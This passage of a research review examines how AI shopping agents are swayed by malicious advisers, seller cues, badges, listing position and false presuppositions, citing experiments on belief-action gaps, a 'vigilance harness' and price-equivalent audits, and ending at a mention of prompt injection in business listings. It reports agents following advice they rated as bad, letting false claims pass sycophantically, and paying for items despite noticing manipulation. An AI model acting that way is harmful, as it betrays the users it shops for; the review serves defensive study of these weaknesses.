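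The YouTubers also resembled one another more than the speakers in the earlier experiment did. A sponsor had paid every YouTuber, whereas the credit card recommendations came from both strangers and romantic partners, with bonuses from nothing to $1,000. When trust and incentives vary less, they can explain less of the variation in anything else, so the correlation would probably have fallen even if the models had been just as vigilant as before. But this smaller variation can't explain why one sentence about incentives raised the correlation.

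The score measures whether a model's judgements are consistent with each other, not whether they are correct. A model that rated a dishonest channel as caring deeply about its viewers, and rated the product highly for that reason, would score well. A model could also lose marks for ignoring a trust rating that was wrong.

Wu and colleagues removed brand and product names from the transcripts so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew about a product. This also made the test less like real shopping, where an agent would see the name and could look up independent reviews. Those reviews may be more useful than any inference about the presenter's motives.

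All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or early 2025, and there appears to be no published replication on newer ones. The closest follow-up, *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), tested six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best of several online listings without falling for a scam, or choose code that would fix a security flaw. Another model, secretly instructed either to help or to mislead them, gave them advice.

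Robinson and colleagues asked each model to rate, from −1 to 1, how much the recommended action would help with its task. On average, all six rated misleading advice below zero and helpful advice above it. This suggests that current models can tell good advice from bad when asked, even in realistic settings. But the models could examine the listings and the code themselves, so they may have judged each suggestion on its merits without considering the adviser's motives. An agent that reads a promise about a battery in an email can't check the claim that way.

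### Recognising an author who means well

An agent also needs to notice when an author is trying to help, or it will ignore good advice. Some evidence suggests that models can do this. In the circle game, models moved further toward the other player's number when both players would benefit from a right answer. In the credit card experiment, the large models gave more weight to a close friend than to a stranger.

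Teachers deliberately influence students for the students' own good. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) adapted the circle game to translation lessons, where the model received either a teacher's deliberate correction or a translation the teacher had revealed by accident. The models changed their answers less in response to the correction. *Beyond Skepticism* counts this as success because the models told the two apart, but a student should usually learn more from a correction than from a translation revealed by accident. The result could equally mean that the models were suspicious of help. The study reuses most of Wu and colleagues' design and tests models from the same period, so it adds little to the evidence that models recognise good intentions.

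### Why models let false claims pass

An agent may fail to question a claim because the user states it as background to a request. Suppose she writes, "Since refurbished batteries last as long as new ones, which of these laptops should I get?" She may have picked up the idea from the dealer's website, but the agent gets it from someone it is supposed to help, with no sign of who first made the claim or why.

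Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested how often models challenge false assumptions in a request. They turned about 13,000 claims into requests that assumed the claim with five levels of strength, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Reasoning made the models 2 to 11 percentage points more accurate overall. The models still left between 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 42% (GPT-OSS 20B) of false claims unchallenged, and between 37% and 70% when the request was most insistent.

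The researchers also read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported a false claim. The model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning in 57% of them, and had presented the evidence selectively or misrepresented it in 43%. Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that when a user seems to want confirmation, models may treat agreement as the desired outcome. If so, the models are responding to the wishes of the user who repeats the claim, not to the aims of whoever started it. Another suggested reason is that developers train reasoning models to reach a single confident answer. A mistake in mathematics often leads to a contradiction that the model can notice, while a false fact may be consistent with the rest of the argument.

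The form of the request also affects how often models object to false statements. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports tests of seven models, including GPT-5.5, in five languages. Sometimes the user asked whether a false statement was true, and sometimes a student or professor asked for reading material related to it. Most of the models objected to the same statements less often when the user only wanted reading material. Across all seven, 65.3% of the responses to those requests contained some objection. Many of these responses softened the objection with praise or partial agreement, and an experiment with 300 people suggests that readers of softened objections may keep their false belief.

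Models also objected less to a false statement when the user attributed it to a textbook rather than a friend. Most of the models rejected more of the same statements when asked directly, so they could often recognise the error and had less reason to rely on the source than a reader with no way to check. A dealer might take advantage of this by attributing his battery figures to the manufacturer's manual.

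These results suggest that an agent should check any claim that matters to a purchase by posing it as a separate question. A model is more likely to reject the claim that a five-year-old battery still holds 100% of its original capacity when asked directly whether that is possible than when it reads the claim while comparing prices.

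## From recognising a bad motive to acting on it

An agent can correctly judge that a dealer's advice is poor and follow it anyway. If the user asked whether the 14-inch laptop suits her office, the agent might answer "probably not" and still order it because the dealer recommended it. A belief-action gap occurs when an agent holds a belief, or would state it if asked, but acts as if it didn't hold that belief.

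A persuaded agent has changed its judgement of the laptop. An agent with a belief-action gap already judges the laptop correctly, so its developer has to get it to act on that judgement when it chooses.

### Putting a number on the gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measure the gap as the value an agent gives up by its own lights. In slightly simpler notation than theirs:

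Gap = max_a′ Σ_s q(s) · V(s, a′) − Σ_s q(s) · V(s, a)

Here q(s) is the probability the agent gives to each state of the world *s*, and V(s, a) is the value of action *a* in that state. The first term is the expected value of the best action available, given the agent's beliefs. The second is the expected value of the action it took.

Suppose the dealer's laptop would leave the user $60 better off if his battery promise is true and $40 worse off if it is false. A laptop from another shop would leave her $20 better off either way. If the agent thinks the promise is 30% likely to be true, the dealer's laptop has an expected value of 0.3 × $60 − 0.7 × $40, or −$10. An agent that buys it anyway has a gap of $30, the difference between the $20 she would have gained from the other laptop and the −$10 expected from this one.

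Not knowing whether the promise is true causes a separate loss. If the agent could find out before choosing, it could expect 0.3 × $60 + 0.7 × $20, or $32, which is $12 more than the other shop's laptop offers. A battery test would therefore be worth up to $12 to an agent that acts on its beliefs. The $30 loss doesn't come from missing information, because the agent already knew enough to avoid it.

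### Six models and an adviser

The best evidence that this happens with advice comes from the experiments in which Robinson and colleagues had another model secretly help or mislead an agent. The agents were GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

In the web task, the agent looked for a video game demo and failed if it reached a page with a virus or ran out of moves. The shopping task used four listings for the same item from Facebook Marketplace or Kijiji. The scams were real listings that the sites later removed. The coding task offered four proposed changes to a program, only one of which worked.

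The researchers gave the adviser, GPT-5, the same information as the agent, plus the right answer. Before each of the agent's choices, GPT-5 wrote a sentence or two of advice. In one shopping task, a 1969 Camaro convertible cost about half as much as some of the other cars. The helpful adviser said the low price called for extra caution, while the malicious one presented it as a saving of more than $40,000.

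| Task | Success with no adviser | With a malicious adviser | With a helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Online listings | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Code merging | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Malicious advice lowered success by 40.6 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. An agent that picked listings at random would find the best deal 25% of the time, and agents with a malicious adviser did slightly worse. Being good at a task gave agents little protection. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 75% of web tasks on its own and in none with a malicious adviser, though in the coding task its success rate fell only from 70% to 60%.

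Yet when asked to rate the advised actions from −1 to 1, the models gave malicious proposals an average of −0.47 and helpful ones +0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could tell good proposals from bad ones and failed because they trusted the adviser too readily.

The ratings support this only in part. The models gave them in answer to a separate question, so they show what a model can work out when asked, which may differ from what it worked out while choosing. Judgement may also matter more than the averages suggest. Gemini and Grok rated malicious proposals lowest and also lost the least to malicious advice. With six models this could be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that a model with a firmer opinion is harder to mislead.

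### Separating the advice from the decision

If a model can rate a proposal accurately but doesn't use the rating, software around the model can use it instead. Robinson and colleagues built such a program, which they call a vigilance harness. It queries the model three times for each decision, in separate conversations, and combines the answers with a formula:

1. The first query shows the model the advice and asks only which action the adviser is recommending.
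2. The second query asks for the value *v* of that action, from −1 to 1. The model doesn't see the adviser's arguments, so they can't sway the rating.
3. The third query asks what the model would do with no advice at all.
4. The program uses *v* to update λ, its estimate of how useful the adviser is, from 0 to 1.
5. The program gives the adviser's action a weight of λ and the model's own choice a weight of τ, which is an estimate of how often the model succeeds unaided. It takes the action with the larger total.

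This λ mixes goodwill with competence, so a kind adviser who is usually wrong would also get a low λ. It is therefore not quite the same as benevolence in Oktar and colleagues' formal model.

The update in the fourth step starts by turning the rating into two likelihoods. The likelihood of such a rating is (1 + v)/2 if the adviser is benevolent and (1 − v)/2 if the adviser is malicious. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the adviser is benevolent:

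P = λ · (1 + v)/2 / [λ · (1 + v)/2 + (1 − λ) · (1 − v)/2]

The program moves λ only part of the way towards this figure:

λ_new = λ + α · |v| · (P − λ)

The constant α limits how fast λ can change, and |v| makes λ change less when the rating is close to neutral. Suppose the dealer recommends the 14-inch and the model rates that purchase at −0.6. The likelihoods are then 0.2 and 0.8, so with a starting λ of 0.5, P is 0.2. With α = 0.5, the new λ is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.5), or 0.41. If the model picks the best listing 68% of the time on its own, its choice has a weight of 0.68, so it follows that choice over the dealer's.

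In the fifth step, if the adviser and the model agree on an action, the program takes it. If they disagree, the program follows the adviser only if λ is greater than τ.

### What the harness gains and loses

Robinson and colleagues compared the harness with a much simpler remedy, a warning in the agent's instructions that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative. The warning told the agent to follow the recommendation only if it believed the recommendation was correct.

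| Safeguard | Success with a malicious adviser | With a helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

Under malicious advice, the harness gained 36.4 points, compared with 18.1 for the warning, but under helpful advice it lost slightly more (17.2 points versus 15.6). The harness is the better of the two, although it makes the model generate more text for each decision.

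However, an agent that ignored every adviser would succeed about 71.2% of the time in both columns. Agents using the harness do slightly worse than that with a malicious adviser and slightly better with a helpful one. The harness protected these agents mostly by making them act as if they had no adviser.

This happens because, with a starting λ of 0.5 and α = 0.5, the formula keeps λ between 0.25 and 0.75 after a single proposal. For λ to exceed a τ of 0.68, the model has to rate the proposal above about 0.85. Helpful proposals in the shopping task averaged only 0.65, so the program must have rejected many of them.

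This behaviour depends on τ. When the researchers set τ to 0.2, below any value λ could take after one proposal, agents in the shopping task always followed the adviser. They succeeded every time with a helpful adviser and never with a malicious one. At 0.8, they went back to their own choices. At 0.5, the formula makes the agent follow a first proposal whenever the model rates it above zero, and agents succeeded 58.3% of the time with a malicious adviser and 93.3% with a helpful one. If half of all advisers were malicious, the success rate would average about 76%, compared with 68% for an agent with no adviser.

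So a harness can do better than ignoring everyone, at least in the shopping and coding tasks. In web navigation, setting τ to 0.5 cut success to 45.8% with a malicious adviser and 33.3% with a helpful one. The models gave even the helpful steps there an average rating of only 0.05, so the ratings were a poor guide. The warning also did better than the harness in an extra experiment with a box-pushing puzzle, where models were worse at spotting bad plans. How much good advice an agent should give up for protection depends on how common bad advice is, but no setting of τ can make up for inaccurate ratings.

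Warnings have other limits. Robinson and colleagues' warning helped in the shopping task (28.3 points) but did almost nothing in the coding task (0.8 points). Studies of dark patterns (page designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make) have found similar weaknesses. *DECEPTICON* (2025) describes agents that were given definitions and warnings, recognised a deceptive element and then talked themselves into clicking it. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), agents remained substantially susceptible to a particular design even when given detailed instructions on how to avoid it.

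A one-line reminder in the prompt can still be worthwhile. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested small models on short stories. Llama-3.1-8B identified what a character knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted what the character would do next only 28.9% of the time. A one-line reminder about the character's mental state raised the second figure to 63.2%, though the model still got more than a third of the predictions wrong.

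### Would a dealer's email have the same effect?

Robinson and colleagues used only four web tasks, ten shopping tasks and ten coding tasks, so a single web task is worth 25 points in a model's score. The fall in average success is too large and consistent to be chance, but the figures for particular models on particular tasks are rough.

The adviser also knew the right answer, which probably exaggerates both effects. A malicious adviser who knows the best listing can aim every argument against it, and a helpful one is never mistaken. A dealer knows his own laptops well but knows less about the user's office and has seen few of the other offers. But the agent can guess that a dealer wants to sell his own stock, whereas the agents in the experiments had no information about what the adviser stood to gain.

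A more serious objection is that the system prompt introduced the adviser. The agents read there, where the company that deploys an agent normally puts its own instructions, that they would receive "an advisor recommendation describing what another player thinks you should do". An agent could reasonably infer that the company had chosen the adviser and expected the agent to listen. A dealer's email comes with no such introduction from the principal.

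The objection can't explain the whole loss, because agents that received the warning still did much worse with a malicious adviser (48.7%) than with none (71.2%). But the warning removed much of the implied endorsement and recovered nearly half of the loss, so the introduction may well have contributed to it. A good test would be to put the same advice on a web page that the agent happens to read.

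The prompts also told agents to answer with only a letter or a number. Most shopping agents can write out their reasoning before they buy, which might help them notice what the tested agents missed.

The harness would need changes before it could handle a dealer's email, because it extracts the recommended action and discards the rest of the message. This did little harm in the experiments, because the agent could already see the listings or the code. But a dealer's email may say that he has replaced a battery or cut the price, and the agent would need those facts.

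The harness also relies on the model's ability to judge the proposal independently. If the agent can't tell whether the 14-inch is a good buy without believing the dealer's battery promise, its rating will be close to zero and λ will hardly move. Knowing the adviser's incentives is most useful in this situation. A developer could start λ lower for a dealer who earns a commission than for an independent reviewer, but Robinson and colleagues started every adviser at 0.5.

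### Is agreeableness to blame?

Robinson and colleagues suggest that the models' trust may come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. This can make models sycophantic, meaning that they agree with users and flatter them. A model that has learned to please its user may also be too willing to go along with anyone else.

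They offer this as a possibility but did not test it. The training rewards a model for satisfying its user, not the adviser, so the explanation works only if the habit of agreeing with users spreads to third parties.

Models also fail to act on information they have correctly identified when there is nobody to agree with. Okcu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, navigate a simple map to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still moved into it. The average belief-action gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first.

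The direction of that change is more reliable than the figures. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its values from its past moves. After the model reasoned, the estimated values predicted only 45% of its moves in new situations, while guessing at random among the four directions would predict 25%.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls the same problem a "knowing-doing gap". In a simple choice task, 89% of a model's explanations identified the right option, but the model did not reliably choose it.

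### Broken links in games

The clearest evidence of a gap without an adviser comes from games against an opponent. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for two gaps in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, one between a model's observations and its beliefs, and another between its beliefs and its actions.

Researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical tool that reads information from a model's internal activity, to find out what the model believed. They also asked the model directly. The probe's answer was more accurate than the model's own in four of five comparisons. A developer who asks an agent what it thinks of a dealer may therefore get a less accurate answer than a probe would give.

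These internal beliefs also had weaknesses. The larger models could identify which of two types of opponent they faced more than 75% of the time when this took one step of inference, but less than 65% when it took two. The models also reacted less and less to new evidence as a game went on. An agent with this weakness might read a dealer's first few emails carefully but miss a change in his behaviour late in a long negotiation.

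To measure the second link, the researchers used a repeated game in which both players choose A or B and the prompt lists the points for every combination. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability, which the model has to estimate from earlier rounds. It can then find the better move with one short calculation.

The models would have increased their expected points in about 95% of games by playing the best response to their own internal beliefs. That figure includes small losses, but the losses were often large. Llama achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, and could have achieved almost all of the rest by playing the best response to its beliefs.

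Part of the reason was simply that Llama favoured the letter A. It often chose A with more than 90% probability when A was the better move, but was much less likely to choose B when B was better. Adding the model's beliefs to the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently raise its score.

Newer models do better. GPT-5.4 mini could have gained by acting on its own stated beliefs in only 8.5% of games with two possible moves, but in 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before they answered, mostly avoided favouring one letter. A purchase involves many more than three options, so a gap between stated beliefs and actions could still matter there even if it nearly disappears in a simple game.

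Sobotka and colleagues also tested versions of Qwen3 that had not been trained to act as assistants, and found the same difference between internal and stated beliefs. They didn't test these versions' choices, so their results don't show whether assistant training widens the gap between belief and action.

### What the advice adds

A general failure to use beliefs can't fully explain the results with advisers either. The same models succeeded 71.2% of the time without advice, so they could usually act on what they knew, but something about the advice stopped them from doing so.

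Text in a model's context may simply have a strong influence on its next step, regardless of any tendency to please people. Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and added a sentence stating that its second-choice move was the correct one. When the model had put less than 70% probability on the move it would otherwise have made, it switched to the suggested move every time. Even when that probability was at least 95%, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed its preference only 9.6% of the time.

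The added sentence appeared in the model's own reasoning, where the model had no reason to suspect an outsider, so a sentence in an email would probably have a weaker effect. But the result supports the harness's most useful feature, which is having the model choose before the advice can influence it. A shopping agent could similarly rank the laptops by specifications and price before it opens the dealer's email.

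Another possible cause is agents' focus on completing their instructions. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) gives this explanation for why agents that noticed a manipulative design often did nothing about it if avoiding it took extra steps. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noticed a ticked box giving consent to share the user's information, but left it ticked. Claude 3.7 also noticed an extra item in the shopping cart and went on to pay, whereas 70% of people who did the same task on their own removed it.

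These causes call for different remedies. If agents are too agreeable, developers may need to train them differently. If the wording of advice influences the agent's next step, it helps to keep the advice out of the conversation in which the agent decides. And if agents rush to finish, the user can make checking part of the task, for example by telling the agent to remove anything she didn't ask for from the cart.

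## How sellers influence shopping agents

The adviser in Robinson and colleagues' experiments knew the right answer and wrote to the agent before every choice. A seller can often reach an agent only through a listing, which people can also read. By rewriting the listing, the seller may be able to change which laptop an agent buys, even though the laptop itself is no better.

Seller influence is any change in an agent's choice caused by something the seller controls, apart from the product and its price. A seller might add "our best-selling model", mention an expert's recommendation, or choose the more flattering of two ways to state a fact. Researchers call these cues. The marketplace controls other cues, such as badges and the order of search results, although a seller can often pay for a better position.

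### When is influence a mistake?

Some cues from sellers give information about the product. If 10,000 people really bought a laptop, that is a modest reason to expect it to work, and an agent may have good reason to pay more for it. Other cues change only the presentation, as when a seller writes "9.6 out of 10" instead of "4.8 out of 5", which gives the agent no good reason to pay more.

Many sales cues both pressure the reader and contain useful information. "Only a few left in stock" hurries the reader, but it also matters to a user who needs 20 laptops, because this dealer may not have enough.

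To show that a cue led an agent to make an error, a researcher needs a case in which one option is clearly better for the user. A changed choice isn't enough evidence by itself. The cue may be true and useful, or the two products may be equally good, in which case the user loses nothing when a slogan decides between them.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, gave models listings that differed only in price or only in rating. When one product was 1% cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4o failed to choose it more than 25% of the time. When one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time. The price errors would cost a user little, since 1% of a $400 laptop is $4, and the models made fewer errors of both kinds as the gaps grew. These error rates don't measure how much an agent would overpay because of a cue.

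### Price-equivalent auditing

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure how much more a product can cost before a cue stops winning the agent's choice. They call this the cue's price-equivalent, and they find it in five steps:

1. They write a matched pair of listings with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications.
2. They add one sentence, the cue, to one of the two descriptions.
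3. They ask a model which product it would recommend to a customer, and tell it to answer only "Left" or "Right".
4. They raise the price of the product with the cue in steps, up to 26% above the other product's price, and ask 24 times at each price.
5. They look for the premium at which the model chooses the product with the cue half the time.

The 24 trials at each price include six for each of four arrangements. The cue is on either product A or product B, and that product appears either first or second. This counterbalancing keeps a model's tendency to choose one product, or whichever appears first, from looking like an effect of the cue.

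Let *g* be the premium, as a percentage of the other product's price, and S(g) the share of trials in which the model chooses the product with the cue at that premium. S(g) is an average over all the product pairs and all four arrangements. The price-equivalent is then:

PE = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

The researchers tested only eight premiums, including zero, so they estimate the price-equivalent by drawing a straight line between the two points on either side of a 50% share. For example, if the share were 60% at a 12% premium and 40% at an 18% premium, the price-equivalent would be 15%.

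Each cue took 1,152 trials, and the main audit took 113,472. The fullest results are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger ones. With headphones, it gave these figures:

| Cue | Sentence in the listing | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate social proof | "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 70% | 1.3% |
| Strong social proof | "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
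| Very strong social proof | The same claim, but with "#1" added and 100,000 customers instead of 10,000 | 100% | 21.4% |
| Authority | "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% |
| Scarcity | "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| Neutral fact | "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 99% | 2.0% |
| Gain/loss framing | "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 72% | 22.3% |

In the last row, the other product's listing stated the same fact as a loss: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it."

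### Why choice rates hide the differences

A test that compares products only at equal prices would not show how much more an expert's recommendation can influence an agent than a printed serial number. At equal prices (third column), the two are about equally persuasive. But GPT-4o switched away from the product with the serial number to save about 2%, while it kept choosing the recommended product until it cost nearly 20% more.

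Choice rates can't show which of several cues is strongest when all of them nearly always win, because the rate can't exceed 100%. Six of the conditions that Buecheler and colleagues tested won at least 95% of the time at equal price, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

Ranking cues by choice rate can even put them in the wrong order. At equal prices, scarcity won more often than gain/loss framing (95% against 72%), yet its price-equivalent was about fourteen times smaller. The rankings can differ because the choice rate measures how often a cue breaks a tie, while the price-equivalent measures how large a price difference it can outweigh. When the listings included the gain/loss sentences, GPT-4o also reacted far less to price, with each extra percentage point having roughly a tenth of its usual effect in the researchers' fitted curves.

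GPT-4o's clearest mistake in the table is its response to gain/loss framing, because both sentences describe the same return rate. It did treat "25% of shoppers" and "1 in 4 shoppers" as equivalent, and likewise ratings out of 5 and out of 10. The relevance of a recommendation also had some effect. On a coffee machine, "recommended by audio experts" was worth only 1.9%, compared with 21.6% for "recommended by coffee experts".

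### What 12.9% means for a laptop

Suppose a rival sells an equally good laptop for $400, and the dealer adds the strong social-proof sentence to his listing. At a 12.9% premium, he could charge about $452 and GPT-4o would still choose his laptop half the time. The sentence would be worth up to $51.60 per laptop, or $1,032 on the user's order of 20.

The agent might be right to pay the extra $51.60 if the sentence were strong enough evidence that the laptop is reliable. Say an unreliable laptop would cost the user $200 in repairs and lost time. Paying extra then makes sense only if the sentence lowers the chance of getting an unreliable one by about 26 percentage points. A true sales figure might lower it a little, but an unchecked sentence from the seller is very unlikely to lower it that much.

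The dollar figures are rough. The researchers tested headphones and coffee machines, and the price equivalent of this sentence ranged from 10% for one pair of headphones to more than 26% for another. It also varied from 10.2% to 17.7% when they reworded the question to the model. They advise trusting the ranking of cues and the rough size of the effects more than the exact percentages.

Real shops could also produce larger figures. When there was no cue, GPT-4o hardly ever paid 10% more for one of two identical products, but price matters less when the products differ. In a mock shop with eight different products (described below), Allouah and colleagues estimated that an "Overall Pick" badge was worth a price increase of 65% to 138%, depending on the model. The marketplace awards that badge, so an agent has more reason to trust it than a seller's own sentence, but this probably doesn't explain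 the whole difference.

### Why the figures are hard to compare between models

A price-equivalent can be high because the cue has a strong pull on the agent or because the agent is not very sensitive to price. In the simplest version of Buecheler and colleagues' theory, the price-equivalent is the cue's pull divided by the agent's price sensitivity. Suppose a cue has the same pull, 2, on two agents, and each 1% of extra price lowers the first agent's preference by 0.2 and the second's by 0.05. The price-equivalents are then 10% and 40%.

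The researchers therefore also offered each model two identical products with no cue and made one 10% more expensive:

| Model | Chose the pricier of two identical products | Strong social proof | Authority | Scarcity | Gain/loss framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0 or less | 7.6% |
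| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | over 110% | 1.9% | 1.2% | over 110% |
| Jev | 0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, kept choosing the best-selling product at more than twice the price. This is weak evidence of the sentence's effect, because Nova Micro also chose the pricier of two identical products almost half the time.

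GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are easier to compare, since both nearly always chose the cheaper of two identical products. An expert recommendation affected GPT-4o's choices as much as a 19.8% price difference, compared with 1.6% for Claude, which suggests that the recommendation really did influence Claude less. But the effects varied widely between products. For Claude, strong social proof was equivalent to a 1.8% price difference when all products were pooled, but to about 10% or more for three of the six product pairs.

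Jev, a 2026 model from TypeSafe AI, gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. Most of the cues had little or no effect on it, but the very strong social-proof sentence was still worth 15.4%. A model that is unaffected by several cues may still be affected by others, and one model's results may not apply to another.

### ABxLab: ten sentences and seventeen models

The most extensive comparison of models comes from ABxLab, a program that alters web pages just before an agent reads them. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) used it in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* to test 17 models in an online shop. Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and was told to add the better product to the cart. The program sometimes inserted a sentence such as "This product is a best seller!" below one product's name.

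They used 50 pairs of products and ten sentences, in more than 80,000 trials. In some trials the two products had different prices and ratings, while in others the researchers matched both. The table gives the average increase, in percentage points, in the chance that a model chose a product because of the sentence:

| Model | Prices and ratings differ | Prices and ratings match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 62.1 |
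| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 9.9 | not tested |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released newer ones.

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are much easier to influence than people. This is true of several models, but GPT-5 and o3 were close to the human figure when the products differed. The study's large figures come from trials in which the sentence was almost the only difference between the products, so following it usually made little difference to the user. The human figure is also rough, because it comes from 30 people who made 50 choices each.

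The ten sentences don't all test for the same weakness. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a real saving, and a sensible shopper should respond to it. The most effective sentence said that the product was the top pick of the review site Wirecutter. That would be useful if true, and an agent with web access could check it, but the agents in the experiment had no way to do so.

Star ratings had a larger effect than most of the sentences. The higher-rated product gained 81.2 points with o4-mini and 5.0 with people. Ratings carry information, but Cherep and colleagues note that they often match objective quality poorly.

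The models mostly ignored the sentences when the instructions included a short description of the user as someone who didn't trust expert recommendations. When the description was of someone who highly valued such recommendations, the models followed the sentences almost every time and paid little attention to price or rating. So a user can protect herself by stating her preferences, but a careless remark about liking expert advice could make her agent very easy to steer.

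### ACES: badges and adverts

Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop, ACES, to find out how agents weigh everything on a results page at once. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They ran about 500 such pages in each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which have since been replaced by newer versions.

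Because the researchers assigned the badges at random, better products were no more likely to get them. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the rate to 24.3% with Claude, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" label lowered the 10% rate slightly, to between 7.9% and 8.9%. Notices that few items remained had little effect or a small negative one, which fits the low price-equivalent of scarcity in Buecheler and colleagues' audit.

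A marketplace has its own reasons for awarding badges, and it may earn more on some products than on others. Its endorsements may therefore be biased, even if it seems sensible for an agent to trust them more than adverts.

Adverts can also increase a product's share despite the penalty for the sponsored label, because sellers buy them mainly to get a better position, and the agents rewarded position far more than they penalised the label. Under the researchers' fitted formula, the two effects together would raise a product's share from 10% in the bottom row to about 25% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 11% with Gemini if its seller bought a sponsored place directly above.

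### Position and speed

All three models in ACES favoured products in the top row. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price, and for Gemini it offset an increase of about 17%. GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured the first column, while Claude favoured the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. Claude could be about five times as likely to choose the same product near the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner.

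The models still favored certain positions when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, so the preference doesn't come from how the models process the page. Telling them to ignore position made little difference.

Other experiments found different preferences. In Buecheler and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o chose the first option in 56.3% of trials. In ABxLab, most models tended to choose the product they saw second when the ratings matched, although GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first nearly every time. The layout may explain part of the difference. Agents in ABxLab opened one page after the other, so they had read the second more recently, while agents in the audit saw both listings together.

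A developer can do more about a listing's position than about most other cues. If the agent receives the listings as text, its software can shuffle them, ask the model several times and take the most common answer. This would stop a seller from profiting by being first on the list, but it wouldn't improve the model's judgment.

When agents negotiate with several businesses, a business's position matters less than its speed. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors. Each agent could search, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. For example, a customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating, and would get no value from a restaurant that lacked either.

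When three identical businesses appeared in the search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the third one more than half the time.

Every model strongly preferred the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepting the third. GPT-4.1 in the contractor market came closest to comparing offers, but it still accepted the first 60% of the time and the third only 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents take the first acceptable offer instead of waiting for a better one.

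This doesn't hurt the user when the offers are equally good, but it can when they differ. When the researchers let agents see 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. With more results, an agent may contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept a poor offer because it arrives early.

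If real agents behave this way, a dealer could gain more from answering within a second than from cutting his price. An agent could remove this advantage by waiting until a fixed time to read any offers. Newer models have replaced all of these, and the market was entirely synthetic, so a developer should check whether a current model still behaves this way before designing for it.

### False claims in a simulated market

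Buecheler and colleagues used only plausible sentences, whereas Bansal and colleagues had some businesses make false claims. A restaurant might invent awards, inflate its number of customers, or warn of food poisoning at its competitors. In two other conditions, the business's description contained a prompt injection.

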